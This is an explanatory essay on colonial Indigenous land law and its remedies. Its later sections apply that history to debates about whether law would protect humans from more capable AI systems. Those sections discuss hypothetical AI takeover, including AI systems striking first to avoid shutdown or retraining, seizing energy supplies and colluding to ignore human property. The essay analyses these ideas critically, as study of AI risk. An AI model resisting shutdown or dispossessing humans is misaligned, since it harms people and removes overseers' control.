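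As of late 2026, the Cowichan ruling is still under appeal. The governments want to overturn at least parts of it, and the Cowichan want title to the rest of the land they claimed. In June, a judge refused a request to reopen the trial from a company that owns land in the area (The Canadian Press, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*, 2026). Quesnel expects the Court of Appeal to consider in early 2027 whether to suspend parts of the ruling (*Repealing DRIPA won't save BC property owners*). Carpay writes that the court will hear the main arguments in November 2027 (*BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners’ property titles*).

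Other First Nations in British Columbia have won title without any broken promise like Douglas's. They must prove that they alone occupied the land in 1846, when Britain asserted sovereignty, and that nobody has lawfully ended their title since. The Nuchatlaht, a nation of about 200 people on Vancouver Island's west coast, relied partly on 8,386 trees that people had stripped of bark or cut for wood, some as early as 1541. A trial judge gave them less than 12 square kilometres. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that an appeal court awarded them all 201 square kilometres they claimed in April 2026, and that the Supreme Court agreed in October to hear the province's appeal.

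These cases are a problem for the argument from delayed remedy, because the claims survived only because there was no treaty. The Washington treaties of the 1850s, by contrast, ended Indian title to most of the land. The Australian High Court's rejection of *terra nullius* in 1992 likewise opened claims for people to whom colonial governments had promised nothing. A government that buys land properly, even at a terrible price, may leave descendants with less to claim than one that never buys it.

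A late ruling can also restrain a taking that is still going on. Much of the land the Nuchatlaht claim is forest, and title would give them a large say over any future logging. That is much closer to restraint in the ordinary sense than a payment for land that became a city a century ago.

### What came back

The table compares the main remedies with the losses. The measures differ, because some claimants sought money and others land.

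| Claim | Old legal form | Remedy | Size against the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneida, 1985 | Intercourse Act of 1793 | Just under $35,000 before interest | Two years' rent on less than 1% of the land sold in 1795 |
| Indian Claims Commission, 1946–78 | Treaties, or long occupancy | $818 million | Value at the date of taking, usually without interest |
| Black Hills, 1980 | Treaty of 1868 | About $105 million, refused | 4% of the 1877 value with compound interest |
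| Ngāi Tahu, 1998 | Treaty of Waitangi and purchase deeds | NZ$170 million | About 1% of estimated losses |
| Nelson tenths, 2025 | Crown grant of 1845 | About 3,000 hectares and NZ$420 million | About three-quarters of the missing reserve acreage, plus the cash |
| Cowichan, 2025 | Orders of 1859–60 reserving villages | Title to about 740 acres, under appeal | 40% of the area claimed |

The Nelson and Cowichan claimants recovered the largest shares because colonial officials had marked out particular land for them, or had orders to do so. But the shares look large partly because the claims covered small areas. Neither case returned the much larger area the same peoples had lost elsewhere.

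These remedies count only towards the fifth measure of restraint, whether the law left a claim that somebody would later honour. On that measure, the legal form clearly helped the Sioux and the Nelson owners, though the Sioux have not wanted the money.

### What made later enforcement possible

Colonial law's most reliable contribution was its written records. Treaties, deeds, survey maps and land registers recorded what governments had promised and who got the land instead. Moody's own department kept the records that exposed his purchase. But officials wrote most of these documents for their own purposes and often left out what Indigenous people said, so oral history and the Nuchatlaht's trees had to supply some of the missing evidence.

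A claim also requires a surviving group that can bring it. Reserves and treaties sometimes helped a people stay together, but many communities survived despite colonial policy, as the Oneidas did after most of them had left New York. The worst dispossession can leave nobody able to sue. In 2002 Australia's High Court rejected a claim by the Yorta Yorta people because they could not show that their ancestors had kept up their traditional laws and customs without a substantial break. Settlers had taken most of their country in the nineteenth century, and the extent of that loss helped defeat the claim.

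All these countries had independent courts, but governments kept Indigenous claims out of them for generations. One method was the American ban on treaty claims. Another was a Canadian law, in force from 1927 to 1951, that made it an offence to raise money for an Indigenous land claim without official permission. Legislators would hardly have worked so hard to block claims if the original law had been meant to leave a remedy.

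Indigenous people regained access to the courts largely through political rights they won later. In Canada, their campaigning helped get Aboriginal rights protected in section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982. In British Columbia, the Conservatives won 63 of 93 seats in October 2026. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Next premier pledges to work with First Nations* (2026) reports that they had promised to repeal a provincial Indigenous rights law, and that some people attribute their success around Vancouver to the Cowichan ruling. Quesnel points out that repealing the law would not undo the ruling, which rests on section 35. To change that section, the province would need the agreement of the federal Parliament and at least seven provinces with half the country's population.

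## What writers on AI draw from this history

Some writers on AI ask a question like the one historians ask about colonial land law. If AI systems came to outmatch humans at almost every task, including war, humans might still own land, houses and companies under earlier laws. These writers disagree about whether the law would keep protecting that property, and human lives, once humans could no longer defend them by force.

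The comparison with colonial history puts humans in the place of Indigenous peoples and AI systems in the place of settlers. It is a loose comparison, because Indigenous peoples had to sell land under rules that newcomers wrote, whereas humans would start out with the courts, the legislatures and nearly all the property.

### Why law might protect humans

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in a 2009 blog post. In a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law with humans as they use to keep the peace among themselves.

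Colonial governments seldom met Hanson's condition, though he does not discuss colonies in that passage. A settler could usually sell his farm to anyone, while an Indigenous owner under pre-emption could sell only to the government. Courts in New South Wales accepted testimony from settlers but not from most Aboriginal people.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose bringing AI systems into the law before those systems outmatch humans. They consider systems at least as capable as people, with goals that conflict with ours. Today such a system would be the property of a company that could switch it off or retrain it. The system and humans would therefore each have a reason to attack first.

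They model this as a game with invented payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A system could, for example, trade a vaccine design for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are together worth more than a successful attack. A contract not to fight would not prevent a war, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

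In that calculation, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later trades are valued less, more trades would generally be needed. But in their own example, discounting could remove the reason for peace. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A party that values each trade just 0.1% less than the last would do better to attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but peace in the model requires very patient parties or very profitable trade.

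It also needs humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AI systems were better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour. Similarly, an AI system short of specialized chips might pay humans to do work that would otherwise tie up those chips. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy, which humans also need, would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

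Land often played the role in colonial history that energy plays in discussions of AI. The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Indigenous trappers for about two centuries and had little use for most of their land. Farmers and sheep owners wanted the land itself, so trade gave them much less reason to leave its Indigenous owners in place.

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi expects humans to live off what they own and does not assume they will have any work to sell. In his view, AI systems that owned property would leave human property alone, because taking it would make every other owner fear losing theirs too. By analogy, he argues that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private and state property, but that doing so would wreck confidence in property everywhere.

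This argument depends on there being many AI systems of different abilities. An older system that expected newer models to make it obsolete would have a reason to defend the rights of owners who no longer work. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single system quickly overtakes everyone else.

### Was total dispossession rare?

Assadi argues that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they conquered. This is broadly true of empires that depended on taxes and labour.

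The cases of colonial Mexico and Fiji do not fit the future Guive Assadi describes. Rulers there depended on Indigenous villages. Assadi tells a similar story about the Mongols in a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farmland into pasture, but an adviser persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would pay better. All these peoples kept land partly because their rulers needed them to work it, whereas in Assadi's future AI systems would not need human labor.

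The settler colonies are a closer match, since the newcomers mostly wanted land and needed its owners less. Indigenous peoples in the United States and New Zealand lost nearly all their land. Assadi accepts that the United States took more than most conquerors did, but he doubts that this served its interests.

The taking of Indigenous land also did little to shake settlers' confidence in their own property. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery in the 1830s, and federal land sales reached a record of about 20 million acres in 1836. White buyers evidently did not expect to lose their own land, since, as Banner argues, their titles no longer depended on Indian ownership.

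Other Indigenous peoples had much better reason to worry, and some acted on it, such as the tribes of the King movement, which agreed not to sell land. But some Māori tribes and many Delawares fought for the governments that were taking Indigenous land, and later lost land themselves. A group can side with the stronger party even when it is likely to be the next target, whether from fear, rivalry or hope of better treatment, and a weaker AI system might do the same.

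### Jefferson's policy and Jackson's

The United States is the hardest case for Assadi, and he addresses it by contrasting two presidents. He says Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming, which would let them live on much less land and give up the rest without harm. In his account, this worked well for the Cherokees and others until Andrew Jackson broke the government's promises. He blames Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out. He also thinks removal was against the United States' own interests, because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers and made later wars worse.

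The record does not support treating Jefferson's policy as a stable alternative to removal. In his 1803 letter, he set out a plan to use debt to obtain land and predicted that Indians would either become American citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. The year before, his government had promised Georgia that it would buy out the Indians' land there. In 1804 Congress authorized him to offer eastern tribes land in the west in exchange for their own, and in 1809 he encouraged a group of Cherokees who were thinking of moving there.

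The policy also did not provide for a tribe that took up farming and then refused to sell, as the Cherokees did after 1819. Jefferson had expected farming to make tribes willing to sell more land. Jackson removed the Cherokees by methods that Jefferson might not have used, but he was also carrying out the promise that Jefferson's government had made to Georgia.

The claim that the government could not keep settlers out is only partly right. The army had evicted settlers from Cherokee land before, though many came back, and in 1830 Jackson chose to withdraw the soldiers who were clearing miners off that land.

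The claim that removal was expensive has better support. The Seminoles of Florida resisted it in a war from 1835 to 1842 that cost the government at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 American servicemen. It is less clear that removal stopped other tribes from negotiating, since the United States made well over a hundred more treaties with Indian nations after 1830. The tribes that signed may have distrusted the government, but many had no better option.

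Even if Jefferson's policy had lasted, the United States would have taken most of the land. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that Indians who farmed might have needed 10% of what they held, leaving the United States to take the rest. That share is not much larger than the 6% that tribes have today. He describes the method as a "semi-coerced sale" and calls it economically rational, without claiming that it was just. He also says he is no expert on the period.

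### Losing most of it peacefully

Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, objects that a strong party can gain by taking part of what a weaker one owns. Assadi agrees that this can happen. He expects AI systems to end up with most property anyway, through higher earnings, and thinks some humans will lose theirs in future wars and revolutions. He mainly argues that humans as a whole would probably not lose everything.

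The bargaining model that Salib and Goldstein use leads to a similar result, though they do not take it that far. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peaceful deal that gives it more. Suppose instead that the AI side had a 90% chance:

- **AI side:** War is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72% of the original resources.
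- **Humans:** War is worth 0.1 × 80 = 8%.
- **Peaceful deals:** Humans end up with between 8% and 28%.

Applied to AI, the raid-or-trade model of Indian treaties predicts peace, but on terms that get worse for humans as they grow weaker.

If AI systems produced enough new wealth, even a small share could make people rich, but whether they got a share would depend on what they still owned when the growth came. Hanson expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in such a world. Lord Normanby similarly argued in 1839 that Māori would benefit as British settlement raised the value of land, but Ngāi Tahu kept too little land to gain much.

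### Does a shared property system help?

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything was rational. He says the islanders were far behind the colonists in technology and had no authorities to negotiate with. In the interview he adds that the two groups had not started out in the same property system. AI systems that developed under human law, by contrast, would share ours.

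Negotiation was possible in Tasmania, since Robinson persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. Colonial governments could also decide for themselves whether a shared system of property existed, as Governor Bourke did when he voided Batman's treaty.

The Cherokees shared much of their law with the Americans around them. They had treaties, the protection of federal statutes and a Supreme Court ruling, and they still lost their homeland. A shared legal system did little for owners who could not refuse to sell, and joining the newcomers' property system could even speed up the loss, as it did under New Zealand's Native Land Court and the Dawes Act.

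Assadi is more convincing when he says that a sudden meeting with a separate and very powerful society would be more dangerous than gradual mixing. But gradual change did not save Māori land. Māori had a treaty and two decades of trade with settlers before the wars of the 1860s.

### How AI systems could leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reject the argument from shared law in an online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They doubt that there would be many AI systems of similar power. Even if there were, they argue, the systems could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as a farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AI systems might also be able to check a partner's honesty by inspecting its workings, and humans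 could not take part in such arrangements.

The supplement adds that people did not respect the property of other cultures until fairly recently. That is too sweeping, since Britain and the United States bought much Indigenous land. But settlers did apply weaker property rules to Indigenous owners than to themselves, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

Assadi argues that the main difference between a hen and a human is communication. People can understand an offer and keep a bargain, so AI systems could make deals with them. He points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, although its legal and business methods are far beyond him. The comparison leaves out the courts and police that protect the ice cream seller. Indigenous peoples could also negotiate, often very well, but this did not secure their land.

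In the AXRP interview, Filan also argues that property rights are hard to restore once someone breaks them. He imagines that each AI system might have a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property. If those chances were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 100 systems would start. Assadi replies that AI systems might police each other, as the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. Filan answers that the United States could hardly have policed its own president.

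Fiji is a partial counterexample to Filan's objection, since the ban on land sales came back a few years after a governor lifted it. But its return depended on a government in London that could overrule the governor and had no great need for the land.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, doubts that such institutions would keep serving humans. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he and his co-authors argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on their work and taxes. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its people. If this is right, owning shares would not keep humans in power for long, because a share's value depends on which rights the state will enforce. Colonial Mexico fits the argument, since the Crown protected villages whose tribute it needed.

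### The conditions each argument needs

Where law did restrain colonists, three things often helped: an outside authority with its own reasons to control them, a court that would hear Indigenous claims, and Indigenous people's ability to impose losses on colonists who seized land. Defenders of shared law rely on these conditions to different degrees.

| Writer | Higher authority | Access to courts | Power to impose costs |
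|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | None above the robots' own law | Implied, since one law covers everyone | Not part of his argument |
| Salib and Goldstein | Human governments and courts, at least at first | Yes, for humans and AI systems | Essential if humans have nothing to trade |
| Assadi | None, though AI systems may police each other | Implied by shared property law | Useful but not essential |

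These proposals differ most from the colonial record in lacking a higher authority. London and the Spanish Crown could sometimes overrule settlers because settlers did not control them. Protection of Indigenous land usually weakened once colonists governed themselves. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to spend their wealth on weapons or political influence, but human officials would have to enforce that ban against AI systems that could make those officials rich. Britain had a similar problem with one of its own officials, Sir William Johnson, who had a private stake in the Fort Stanwix purchase.

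A group can also lose access to courts when it needs them most. In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's own suit against Georgia because it did not count the nation as a foreign state. The Cherokees won the following year through a white missionary's appeal.

Salib and Goldstein take the power to hurt an attacker more seriously than the other two defenders do. They suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked, which would hurt the attackers much more than it would hurt most people. Colonial history gives this idea some support. The Shawnees helped keep settlers out of Kentucky by making it dangerous to grant land there, until Virginia's militia defeated them.
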